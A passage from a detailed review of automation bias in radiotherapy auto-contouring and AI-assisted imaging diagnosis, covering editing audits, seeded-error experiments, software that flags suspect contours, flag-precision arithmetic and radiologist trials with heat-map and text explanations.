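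Simple arithmetic shows how agreement between clinicians can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose the software places an edge *b* millimetres from the truth and each clinician leaves a share *s* of that error uncorrected. Clinician 1's edge is then off by *sb* + *e*₁ and clinician 2's by *sb* + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their individual slips. The distance between their edges is the difference between *e*₁ and *e*₂, so it does not depend on the size of the software's error.

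Suppose two oncologists draw an edge by hand, one 3 millimetres too far out and the other 3 millimetres too far in, so their lines are 6 millimetres apart. If they instead start from a line 10 millimetres too far out and correct it about as much as the average physician in Essen did, they finish 6.5 and 7.5 millimetres too far out. Their lines are now only 1 millimetre apart, but each error is more than twice as large as before.

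The prostate study calls for some caution because Arjmandi and colleagues do not say whether the two oncologists also sat on the panel that drew the reference. If they did, the reference would tend to resemble their manual contours. The distance measurements are also hard to reconcile. The two oncologists' manual prostate contours measured about 16 millimetres apart, yet each was within 6 millimetres of the reference, and the ten extra patients may not fully explain the discrepancy. The Dice scores show a more coherent pattern.

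Arjmandi and colleagues acknowledge that the oncologists may have judged the edited contours good enough and chosen to stop there. The researchers did not record editing times, which might have helped to distinguish a decision to save time from an oversight.

Their dose results could easily be falsely reassuring. When the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the clinical criteria. But they seem to have judged each plan by the contours it was made for, and a plan can cover a contour perfectly even if the contour leaves out part of the prostate. They also calculated the dose that a plan made for the reference would give to the other contours, but this test had the same weakness. The dose that covered 95% of the PTV fell from 70 gray to 46 and 57 gray for the two oncologists' manual contours, but only to 59 and 67 gray for their edited ones. The edited contours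 did better because they were too small in the middle of the prostate and so lay more fully inside the high-dose region.

Errors missed during editing can also end up in the data that researchers treat as correct. TotalSegmentator is a public collection of CT scans with contours that a network drew and people then corrected. *CTARR* (2024), a paper on finding body regions in scans, shows examples of TotalSegmentator labels far from the organs they name, most likely because the annotators missed the network's mistakes. A network trained on such data could learn the errors, and a test on the same data would count them as correct.

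For the same reason, a low number of edits does not prove that a contour is good. In *BAT-RM* (2026), 13 readers made few changes to a network's contours for cervical cancer. The most experienced edited an average of 0.4 slices per patient and the least experienced 1.7. The paper takes the small number of edits to the femoral heads, small bowel and body outline as confirmation that the network was highly accurate there. It may have been, but readers who leave most of an error in place would also make few edits.

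### Watching for a fall in editing

Hospitals can record how much staff edit auto-contours, even though they cannot repeat the Essen experiment every month. *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, describes a pilot of this at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus. A monitoring program stored each auto-contour when the software produced it and again after staff had finished the plan, then measured how similar the two versions were. The pilot covered more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024, and four radiographers edited the contours of the organs at risk.

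For 13 of the 14 structures, staff edited less in routine use than evaluators had when the department first tested the software. Only one of the four radiographers still corrected the brain contours about as much as the evaluators had. Doolan and colleagues showed the staff these results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average surface Dice score against the auto-contours fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means the radiographer was editing much more heavily.

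Doolan and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced automation bias. The result shows that feedback can change behaviour quickly, but the contours may not have improved. A radiographer who has just learned that a program is measuring their edits might start changing lines that were already acceptable. Ten days is also too short to show a lasting effect. Two of the poster's authors work for Inpictura, the company that makes the monitoring program.

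Other departments have seen the same decline and found it similarly hard to interpret. In the London audit of 1,255 patients, Mason and colleagues found that the share of contours staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40% over 18 months. Some of the rise came from changes to the software and local practice, but the share still rose when the researchers excluded the affected organs. Staff said they had stopped correcting contours in places that would not affect the plan, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends. Mason and colleagues think this and automation bias probably both contributed. At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Nealon, Han and Kry (2024), in *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software*, plotted how much five dosimetrists edited contours across 500 head and neck patients. Editing declined over time in 27 of the 150 plots.

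*Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (Simões, van der Velden and colleagues, 2026) examined how the amount of editing relates to contour quality. The Amsterdam study selected lightly, moderately and heavily edited contours by five radiographers, then asked all five to judge them without knowing whose they were. The radiographer who changed the left parotid gland least received the lowest ratings for that organ, but the one who changed the oral cavity most extensively also received lower ratings there. A department that simply encouraged more editing could therefore make some of its contours worse.

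This kind of monitoring works best for deciding whose contours to look at. The Christie hospital in Manchester tracks how closely final contours match those of its own software for outlining the brain and spine. Ingram, Sitch and colleagues plan to break the figures down by clinician to look for automation bias, as they explain in *Developing an in-house target AI contouring model for craniospinal patients* (2026), an abstract published by ESTRO.

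### Seeded errors at MD Anderson

Researchers can learn more by inserting errors and seeing who finds them. A team at MD Anderson has done this twice with the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program that draws contours and makes treatment plans, intended mainly for hospitals with few specialists. In the earlier study, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues told participants that they were evaluating how easy the program was to use, without mentioning that some cases contained errors.

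| Reviewers | Material | Inserted errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five radiation therapists | 15 CT scans | Scan that cut off part of the patient; wrong treatment border; wrong centre point for the beams | Four caught all three; one noticed them but approved the scans |
| Four oncology residents | Ten prescription forms | Wrong dose; wrong lymph node region | 75% caught |
| One physicist | Ten sets of contours | Ten missing slices in a target; a target without one of its sides | One of two caught |
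| Three physicists | Five sets of contours | Ten missing slices in a target | None caught |

After testing the first physicist, the researchers fixed a software fault that had hidden edits to the contours. They also left out the target with a missing side, because that physicist had pointed out that physicians, not physicists, check the accuracy of a CTV. The remaining three physicists still approved a target with ten slices missing.

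The physicists were not necessarily careless. They also had to find and upload each file and match structure names, and they checked the contours in a PDF instead of their usual planning software. They saw the review mainly as a step to complete before planning could continue. Several said that contouring was not part of their job and that they did not feel comfortable questioning the program or a physician's judgment. In the interviews at English cancer centres, radiographers and physicists similarly left accountability for contours to the oncologist. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the review they studied could not serve as a check on contours and that an oncologist must review them thoroughly before approving the plan.

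Half of the residents failed to notice the incorrect lymph node region, and they complained that the form squeezed too much into one list. After the researchers separated the regions by side of the body, five new residents caught both errors. This is a small result, but it came from presenting the same information more clearly, without explaining how the software worked.

In September 2026, Court, Douglas and colleagues published *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, which tested a different failure, in which the user types the wrong instructions and the program follows them. Five physicists from MD Anderson reviewed automated plans for 20 prostate patients. Five of the plans had the wrong dose, the wrong PTV margin or both. The contours contained no seeded errors.

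The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one, although the article is inconsistent about whether there were two or three wrong prescriptions. Margin errors were much harder to catch. Four plans had a margin of 3 millimetres in every direction, although the protocol for the prostate required 4 millimetres at the back and 6 elsewhere. Two physicists did not comment on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also raised false alarms on 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. The physicist with 14 false alarms objected to 18 of the 20 plans, and such frequent warnings give an oncologist little help in finding the real errors.

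For half the plans, the program had added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of the PTV. This made no difference, perhaps because the physicists did not expect such information there. An explanation beside a contour could fail in the same way if it appears where reviewers do not look. In a further round, the researchers added a reference outline 5 millimetres outside the CTV, but this did not reduce the false alarms either. The physicists said a three-dimensional margin is difficult to measure by hand. Those who tried to recreate it found small differences between planning programs and mistook them for errors.

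Court and colleagues suggest giving each hospital default margins and warning users as soon as they change one. They also propose automatic checks, which suit margins well because the protocol specifies their exact width. Software that checks contours has to estimate whether a line is wrong, because no protocol specifies exactly where the edge of a particular patient's prostate lies.

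## Software that flags suspect contours

A program can flag contours that are probably wrong, without explaining them, so that the clinician knows where to look. It does this either by comparing each contour with the scan or by using signals from the network that drew it. An early proof of concept, *Automatic identification of segmentation errors for radiotherapy using geometric learning* (2022), estimated the error across the whole surface of one head and neck organ without a reference contour.

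### Rebuilding a contour from the scan

Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, trained a model on contours that clinicians had approved. The model rebuilds a new contour from the scan, and a large difference between the two versions suggests an error. The method does not need access to whatever drew the contour, so it suits quality checks in clinical trials, where some contours come from software and others from people. Two of the researchers belong to the British group that checks radiotherapy quality in these trials.

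In training, the program takes an approved contour as a grid of labels, 1 inside the organ and 0 outside, and flips some of them at random. A U-Net learns to work out which labels have flipped, with the intact CT scan as a guide. The scrambling has 1,000 levels, and at level *t* the chance that a label flips is

(1 − *ā*ₜ)/2,

where *ā*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At the highest level about half the labels flip, which leaves only noise.

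To check a contour, the program scrambles it to levels 700, 800, 900 and 1,000, rebuilds it from each, and averages the results. At level 1,000 almost nothing of the original labels remains, so the model effectively redraws the organ from the scan. The check is therefore much like running a second contouring network, and it will reproduce any mistake that recurs in its training contours.

The program then colours the places where the two versions differ. A voxel inside both scores 0, and a voxel inside only one scores its distance to the nearest voxel where they agree. Dronne and colleagues trained separate models for the brainstem and the spinal cord on about 2,000 patients each and tested them on 278. They inserted errors by adding or removing 2-millimetre slices, or by widening the cord contour. They compared their models with an older one, a variational autoencoder, which compresses the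 scan and contour together into a short code and rebuilds both from it.

The table gives the average score in the region of the inserted error, before and after the researchers inserted it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant rise.

| Inserted error | Older model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem, 2 slices missing at the top | 0.11 → 0.17 | 0.08 → 1.11* |
| Brainstem, 1 slice missing at the top | 0.16 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.59* |
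| Brainstem, 1 extra slice at the top | 0.64 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.41 |
| Brainstem, 2 extra slices at the top | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.64 → 0.41 |
| Brainstem, 1 slice missing at the bottom | 0.39 → 0.64* | 0.39 → 0.60* |
| Brainstem, 1 extra slice at the bottom | 0.40 → 0.62* | 0.26 → 0.68* |
| Cord, 3 extra slices at the top | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.93* |
| Cord, 2 extra slices at the top | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
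| Cord, 1 extra slice at the top | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.42 |
| Cord, 1 slice missing at the top | 0.32 → 0.75* | 0.20 → 0.76* |
| Cord, widened | 1.01 → 0.68 | 1.02 → 1.09* |

The diffusion model responded to seven of the eleven errors and the older model to three. Dronne and colleagues think the older model relies more on the typical shape of the organ because its compression blurs the scan. Neither model responded to extra slices at the top of the brainstem. Many of the training contours predate clear guidelines and vary at such boundaries, so an extra slice may have brought a contour closer to the average that the models had learned.

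The program could miss an error in an individual patient even though the average score rose significantly across 278 patients. The spinal cord's average rose from 1.02 to 1.09 when the researchers widened the contour, but individual scores varied by far more than that, so a threshold could hardly separate the widened cords from the normal ones. Missing brainstem slices look much easier to detect, but the researchers measured the score where they knew the error was, which a reviewer would not know. Over the whole brainstem, removing five slices raised the average from 0.32 to 0.94, with standard deviations of 0.64 and 1.24.

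Dronne and colleagues do not report what share of errors the program would flag at a given threshold, or how many good contours it would flag by mistake. They have not tested it with clinicians and have yet to test it on real errors. Four reconstructions take about 18 seconds per organ, compared with half a second for the older model. The delay does not matter if the program runs before the review, but checking sixteen organs would take nearly five minutes with a patient waiting on the treatment table.

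### Training a network to be uncertain in the right places

An uncertainty map can also flag errors, provided the uncertain voxels are the mislabelled ones. Researchers in Leiden tried to train a Bayesian network to be uncertain in those voxels. Such a network stores ranges of values, rather than single values, for some of its weights. The program runs the network several times with weights drawn from those ranges and computes uncertainty from the averaged probabilities. The group had already compared two Bayesian networks in *Comparing Bayesian Models for Organ Contouring in Head and Neck Radiotherapy* (Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues, 2021). Mody's later thesis reports that their probabilities were about equally well calibrated, but that one network showed more of its uncertainty where the contour was wrong.

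Mody, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation*, then changed the training. They sorted voxels by whether the label was right and whether the uncertainty was above a threshold, and rewarded the network for a high value of

(right and certain + wrong and uncertain) / all voxels.

Averaging over many thresholds meant the researchers did not have to choose one. They ignored patches of mismatch too narrow to hold a three-by-three block of voxels within a slice, because experts' own contours differ by about that much.

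The formula alone is a poor test of a warning system. If a network is certain about all 1,000 voxels and wrong about 50 of them, it still scores 0.95. Mody and colleagues therefore also measured how well uncertainty separated wrong voxels from correct ones. On prostate scans from the clinic that supplied the training data, a randomly chosen wrong voxel had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one about 96% of the time. But averaged over the range of thresholds, only about 30% of the voxels marked as uncertain were wrong, because correct voxels are so numerous that even a small share of them can outnumber the wrong ones.

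The new training raised each of these figures by only about one percentage point. When the network was trained on head and neck scans from American patients and tested on scans from Chinese patients, the 96% figure fell to 66%. A group of five ordinary networks did about as well overall as the new method but needed about three times as many weights.

Clinicians tested only one of the tools in the thesis, the AI pencil. Mody suspects that showing uncertainty for each voxel may overload clinicians, but that they may not know what to edit if they see only a single value for a slice or organ.

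### The "feeling of error" inside a network

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, looked for warning signs in a network's internal values instead of its output. Psychologists use "feeling of error" for the unease people have when their reasoning has gone wrong. Here it is a metaphor for a pattern in those values that tends to accompany bad contours.

Ma and colleagues adapted MedSAM, a general medical segmentation network, to outline prostate tumours on MRI and pancreatic tumours on CT. MedSAM divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of six layers. This small network converts the list into 1,536 new values, of which only about eight per patch are above zero, and then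 rebuilds the original list from them. Because so few values are active at once, each tends to respond to one kind of feature. The researchers call these values concepts.

Some concepts match anatomy, and a concept was named after an annotated structure if the patches that activated it overlapped sufficiently with that structure. In one failed prostate case, the concepts for two zones of the gland were active, as in a successful case, but the tumour concept was barely active. Failed contours generally had fewer active concepts and lower values.

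A classifier called XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, used the concepts from all six layers to predict failure. It learned from cases whose Dice score against a reference contour was below a set threshold. Ma and colleagues graded it with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures it flagged with the share of its flags that were right:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

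F1 was 0.45 with concepts from the earliest layers, 0.58 with concepts from the deepest, and 0.64 with concepts from all six layers. A detector that flagged 64% of failures and was right in 64% of its flags would score 0.64.

The usual alternative is to flag a contour when the network's output probabilities look doubtful. Ma and colleagues found that stricter settings caught more failures but also flagged borderline contours that were clinically acceptable, and "correcting" those made them worse. Raising F1 by 20 points lowered the Dice score by 8 to 10 points. The concept classifier did better on both measures.

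The program made these corrections automatically, however, by deleting the patches it judged wrong. A clinician who sees a needless flag can leave the contour alone, so in a clinic false flags would probably waste time more than reduce accuracy. Deleting patches also cannot restore tumour that the network missed, and missed tumour is the more dangerous error in a radiotherapy target. The comparison was uneven too, because the classifier was trained on labelled failures and the output-based methods were not.

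On 158 prostate scans from a different dataset, the output-based methods did no better than guessing. The concept classifier ranked a failure above a success about 74% of the time. At the threshold that caught 95% of failures, it also flagged 64% of the good contours. (The paper's definition of this last figure swaps the two rates, but only the usual definition fits its statement that lower is better.)

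Ma and colleagues say the classifier explains why a contour failed, but the explanation is limited. An oncologist can learn from an inactive tumour concept that the network did not respond to the area as it usually does to tumours, but not whether the cause was poor contrast, an artefact or an unusual tumour. Some of the most predictive concepts have no meaning that a person can interpret, and the researchers acknowledge that they have found associations with failure, not causes. They have yet to separate boundary errors from errors of size or shape.

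Two radiologists agreed with the names given to a sample of the concepts. They did not review contours with and without the warnings, so the study does not show whether the concepts help anyone find an error. A hospital would also need the vendor's permission to read a commercial network's internal values, whereas the reconstruction method needs only the scan and the contour.

### How many flags are right

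The usefulness of a flag depends on both the detector and how common bad contours are. In the NHS England evaluation, 3.5% of sets of AI contours needed major edits. At that rate, a department reviewing 2,000 sets would have 70 bad ones. If its software flagged 80% of bad sets (its sensitivity) and 10% of good ones (its false alarm rate), it would flag 56 of the 70 bad sets and 193 of the 1,930 good ones. Only 56 of the 249 flags, or 22%, would be right.

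In general, if *b* is the share of bad sets, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to the invented detector and to the rates that Ma and colleagues measured on the second prostate dataset. The second value of *b* comes from the NHS sets, about 20% of which needed more than minor edits. The 64% in the last row is a rough estimate of the share of failures in the prostate dataset, inferred from the scores of the methods that did no better than guessing.

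| Bad sets | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flags that are right | Unflagged sets that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 80% | 10% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 3.5% | 95% | 64% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 95% | 64% | 27% | 3.4% |
| 64% | 95% | 64% | 72% | 20% |

A detector can therefore look good on a test set full of failures but mostly raise false alarms in a clinic. If the contouring software improves, the flags will be right less often even though the detector has not changed, and staff may start to ignore them. When bad contours are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few errors. In the first row, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags from 22% to 27%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 37%.

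An unflagged set is less likely than average to be bad, but in the example 14 of the 1,751 unflagged sets are. Whether those are caught depends on whether clinicians still check unflagged sets. Suppose clinicians working alone find 75% of the bad sets, close to the share of seeded errors that the Cambridge clinicians removed. They miss about 18 of the 70. If flags help them find 95% of the flagged bad sets and they check the rest as before, they miss about 6. If they stop checking unflagged sets, they miss about 17, so the software has saved them time but made treatment hardly any safer. Even if they keep checking, they could miss more than 6, because the errors the software misses may also be the hardest for people to see.

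All of this assumes that reviewers agree on which contours are bad, but reviewers of treatment plans often disagree about what to flag. *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022) tested a plan-checking tool against three head and neck physicians. Of the organs flagged by at least one physician, 83% were flagged by only one. If contour reviewers disagree as much, whether a flag counts as right will depend heavily on whose judgment the researchers use.

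### Which errors change the dose

One way to settle such disagreements is to count an error as serious only if it changes the dose, which many errors do not. Mody made automated treatment plans for 100 head and neck patients and found that using auto-contours instead of manual ones barely changed the dose or the predicted risk of complications. A program that flagged every difference between those contours would have wasted much of the reviewers' time.

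Clinicians are not very good at telling by eye which contour differences matter. In *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations on the organ at risk dose*, Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025) showed four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists 54 altered target contours from 14 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They asked them whether each change would make the dose to nearby organs better, worse or no different, and compared the answers with standardised treatment plans.

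The participants called 46% of the harmless changes "worse". Four changes reduced the dose to the organs, but nobody identified any of them. Agreement between pairs of participants, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. Kappa is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. Two people who agree on 80% of cases when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6.

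Willmann and colleagues conclude that clinicians may make many unnecessary corrections, whereas physicians in the Essen experiment corrected too little. These findings can both be true because the tasks were different, and a physician can worry about a harmless contour but still not move a harmful one far enough.

Software may be better than oncologists at judging how a change to a contour affects the dose. In *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*, Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues (2024) used a network that estimates the dose from contours in seconds, without the usual planning process. Comparing its estimates for the original and altered contours gives the expected change in dose. On a test set of 54 contour variants, the network was more accurate than three oncologists. In *How sensitive are Deep Learning based Radiotherapy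 Dose Prediction Models to Variability*, Kamath, Poel and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.92 between the dose changes their model predicted and those in reference plans. The ARTORG Center (2025), the Bern institute where Kamath did the research, notes that performance varied between parts of the body.

The survey covered only the dose to healthy organs, which is a serious limitation for a target contour. If an altered contour leaves out part of the tumour, the beams may spare a neighbouring organ and the change will count as "better", although the patient is worse off. A checking program would also have to weigh the dose to the missed tumour, and for that it would need the tumour's true boundary.

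The group has built two tools on the dose predictor. AutoDoseRank orders alternative contours by their expected effect on organs. *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections* (Kamath) reports that it ranked them more accurately than three of four experts. *ASTRA* (Kamath, Poel and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, tested on scans of 100 glioblastoma patients, that colours the parts of a contour where a small shift would change the dose most. A reviewer could use such a map to decide where to look first, even if no software had flagged an error. In the published comparisons, however, clinicians competed against the dose predictor rather than using it to review contours, so it is still unclear whether it would help them correct harmful differences and leave harmless ones alone.

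## Trials in diagnosis: do explanations expose wrong advice?

To test whether an explanation helps clinicians catch errors, researchers have to give it to clinicians whose software is sometimes wrong and count the errors they catch. Such trials are rare in contouring, but researchers have run several in diagnosis, mostly with doctors reading mammograms and chest radiographs. In one, heat maps halved the number of wrong recommendations that radiologists followed. In others, explanations made no measurable difference when the advice was wrong. The results probably differ partly because the researchers produced the errors and explanations in different ways.

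### How such a trial works

Researchers choose cases whose right answer they know, for example from a biopsy or years of follow-up. They give doctors advice that is right for most cases and wrong for the rest, without revealing which is which. Some doctors see only the advice, and others also see an explanation. Ideally, the doctors also judge the cases without advice, to show how well they do alone.

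Accuracy when the advice is wrong is the result that matters most, and overall accuracy can hide it. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong,

overall accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy with right advice + *w* × accuracy with wrong advice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the advice is wrong and that an explanation makes doctors more willing to accept whatever the software recommends. Their accuracy rises from 85% to 92% when the advice is right and falls from 50% to 30% when it is wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85.8%, but the doctors miss many more of the software's errors.

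Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. To help clinicians question the software, an explanation has to make them reject wrong advice more often without making them reject much more right advice.

### How far wrong advice misleads radiologists

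In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues in Germany and the Netherlands published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. RSNA, which published the study, describes it in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard description of the findings that helps decide the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the software, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

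Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. These gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Isolating the harm would require knowing how well the same radiologists classified the 12 mammograms without any suggestion.

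The software could also display a heat map. Accuracy still fell, but the experiment did not compare radiologists with and without the map, so the fall might have been larger without it.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include an unaided round. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial program that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen many cases on which the program was wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

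For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided (equivalent to finding 10) and 39% with AI (5 or 6). With AI, their gaze also settled on fewer points, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. The change was small, but Hall quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with false marks when they used the program, and only 21% when they didn't. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the program marked three regions on a normal mammogram but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram unaided, and only two did so with AI.

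The readers may also have been less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. This would lower sensitivity and raise the share of normal cases cleared, as Taib and colleagues found. The experiment cannot rule this out because the AI round always came second, as the uncertainty map did in Lund. However, the readers' eye movements did not change when the AI was right, which is some evidence against this explanation.

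Experiments like these include far more wrong advice than screening software normally gives. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this trial alongside the smaller experiments. So AI can improve screening overall and still mislead readers in the cases it gets wrong. The review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so general teaching about AI may not be enough to protect them.

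### Heat maps that halved the errors

The best result for heat maps comes from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and his team asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read them first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with Grad-CAM heat maps as well. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like categories by one step to make those recommendations wrong but plausible.

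For half of the altered readings, the radiologists saw the recommendation before they judged the images. For the other half, they saw it after an initial reading, and the researchers counted how often the radiologists changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice.

| | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first reading to match wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

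The adjusted analysis gives smaller reductions in the odds of following wrong advice (44% in the first row and 39% in the second) than the raw counts, which imply about 60% in both.

The least experienced radiologists gained the most from heat maps. They followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations shown first without the maps, and 20.0% with them. The most experienced followed 30.0% without the maps, and still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with them. But there were only two radiologists at each level of experience, so one person's habits could have produced much of this difference.

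The heat maps always came in the third reading, after the radiologists had already seen each examination twice. The researchers also created the errors by changing the network's recommendation, not the network itself. They probably left the heat maps unchanged, in which case the maps would have shown what the network used to reach its original recommendation, and a radiologist might have noticed that they did not match the altered category. When a network makes a real mistake, the map comes from the same computation as the mistake and may well support it.

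In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane is more cautious about heat maps than these results might suggest. He writes that a heat map shows where, not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He wants residents to treat it as a reason to look again, never as reassurance.

He also advises them to form their own reading before they open the AI's output. His team's experiment only weakly supports this. Radiologists who had already read the images still gave up a correct answer in a third of the altered cases, nearly the same rate as when they saw the advice first.

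### Explanations made to fit the advice

An experiment at Johns Hopkins University in 2022 used explanations that matched the wrong advice. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each judged eight chest radiographs online with help from "ChestAId", supposedly a program as good as an expert. Radiologists had in fact prepared both the advice and the explanations.

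The advice was right for six of the radiographs and wrong for two. The researchers randomly varied which two had wrong advice, so the same radiograph came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. This makes the comparison between right and wrong advice fairer than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the program had found the two images similar.

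| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box around a region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The box was clearly better when the advice was right (*p* < 0.001). When the advice was wrong, the two explanations did not differ significantly, although the researchers say they may have had too few such cases to detect a difference. With a quarter of the advice wrong, overall accuracy was about 75.5% with the box and 70.5% with the example. Taken at face value, these figures mean the box would give higher overall accuracy unless the software were wrong more than 75% of the time. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the box and might not notice that its physicians were wrong in three out of four cases where the software was wrong.

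Every group received both advice and an explanation, so it is unclear how much either explanation helped or harmed. The physicians opened each radiograph before they saw the advice, but did not have to record a diagnosis at that point.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", which they defined as how quickly a physician came to agree with the advice. Physicians with the box agreed sooner, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful than the other group did, or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so asking them which explanation worked better would not have revealed the difference in speed.

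The effect of the box also depended on who used it. When the advice was right, the box was better than the example for non-radiologists only if the program's reported confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. The first reviewers of contours also come from different professions, so a display tested on one profession might not work the same way for the others.

### Explanations from a biased model

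Explanations should be most useful when software makes systematic errors, because they might show that it relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with image-based explanations from models they had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states.

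Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Compared with working without AI, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, and 11.3 points less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce this harm.

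This is a harder test than the one in Milan, because the explanations belonged to the model that made the errors. It also shows why a faithful heat map is not enough, since the clinician still has to notice that the model is using the wrong part of an image and realise what that means for the prediction. Few hospital clinicians read images for a living, so radiologists might have done better. Jabbour says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that much work remains on explaining a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

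### When explanations helped and when they added little

Some experiments have found that explanations clearly help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Those who saw explanations with the AI's output had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw the output alone (*p* = 0.010). Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased cases identified and the share of healthy cases cleared.

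Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the improvement must have come from the healthy cases. Radiologists with explanations cleared about 77% of these, compared with about 68% for those without. The explanations seem to have helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find lesions they would otherwise have missed.

A trial with 35 neurosurgeons was less encouraging. They read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rates this trial among the more reliable studies, reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. These figures combine cases where the AI was right and wrong, so they could hide a benefit from the heat map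 when the AI was wrong if it also lowered accuracy when the AI was right.

The form of an explanation matters when the advice is text. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists used advice from a large language model. They did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, which also helped them judge when to rely on the advice. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although radiologists are used to such lists. This may be because a doctor can check each step against the patient, whereas a list gives several plausible answers without the reasoning behind them.

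### A graph of predictions over time

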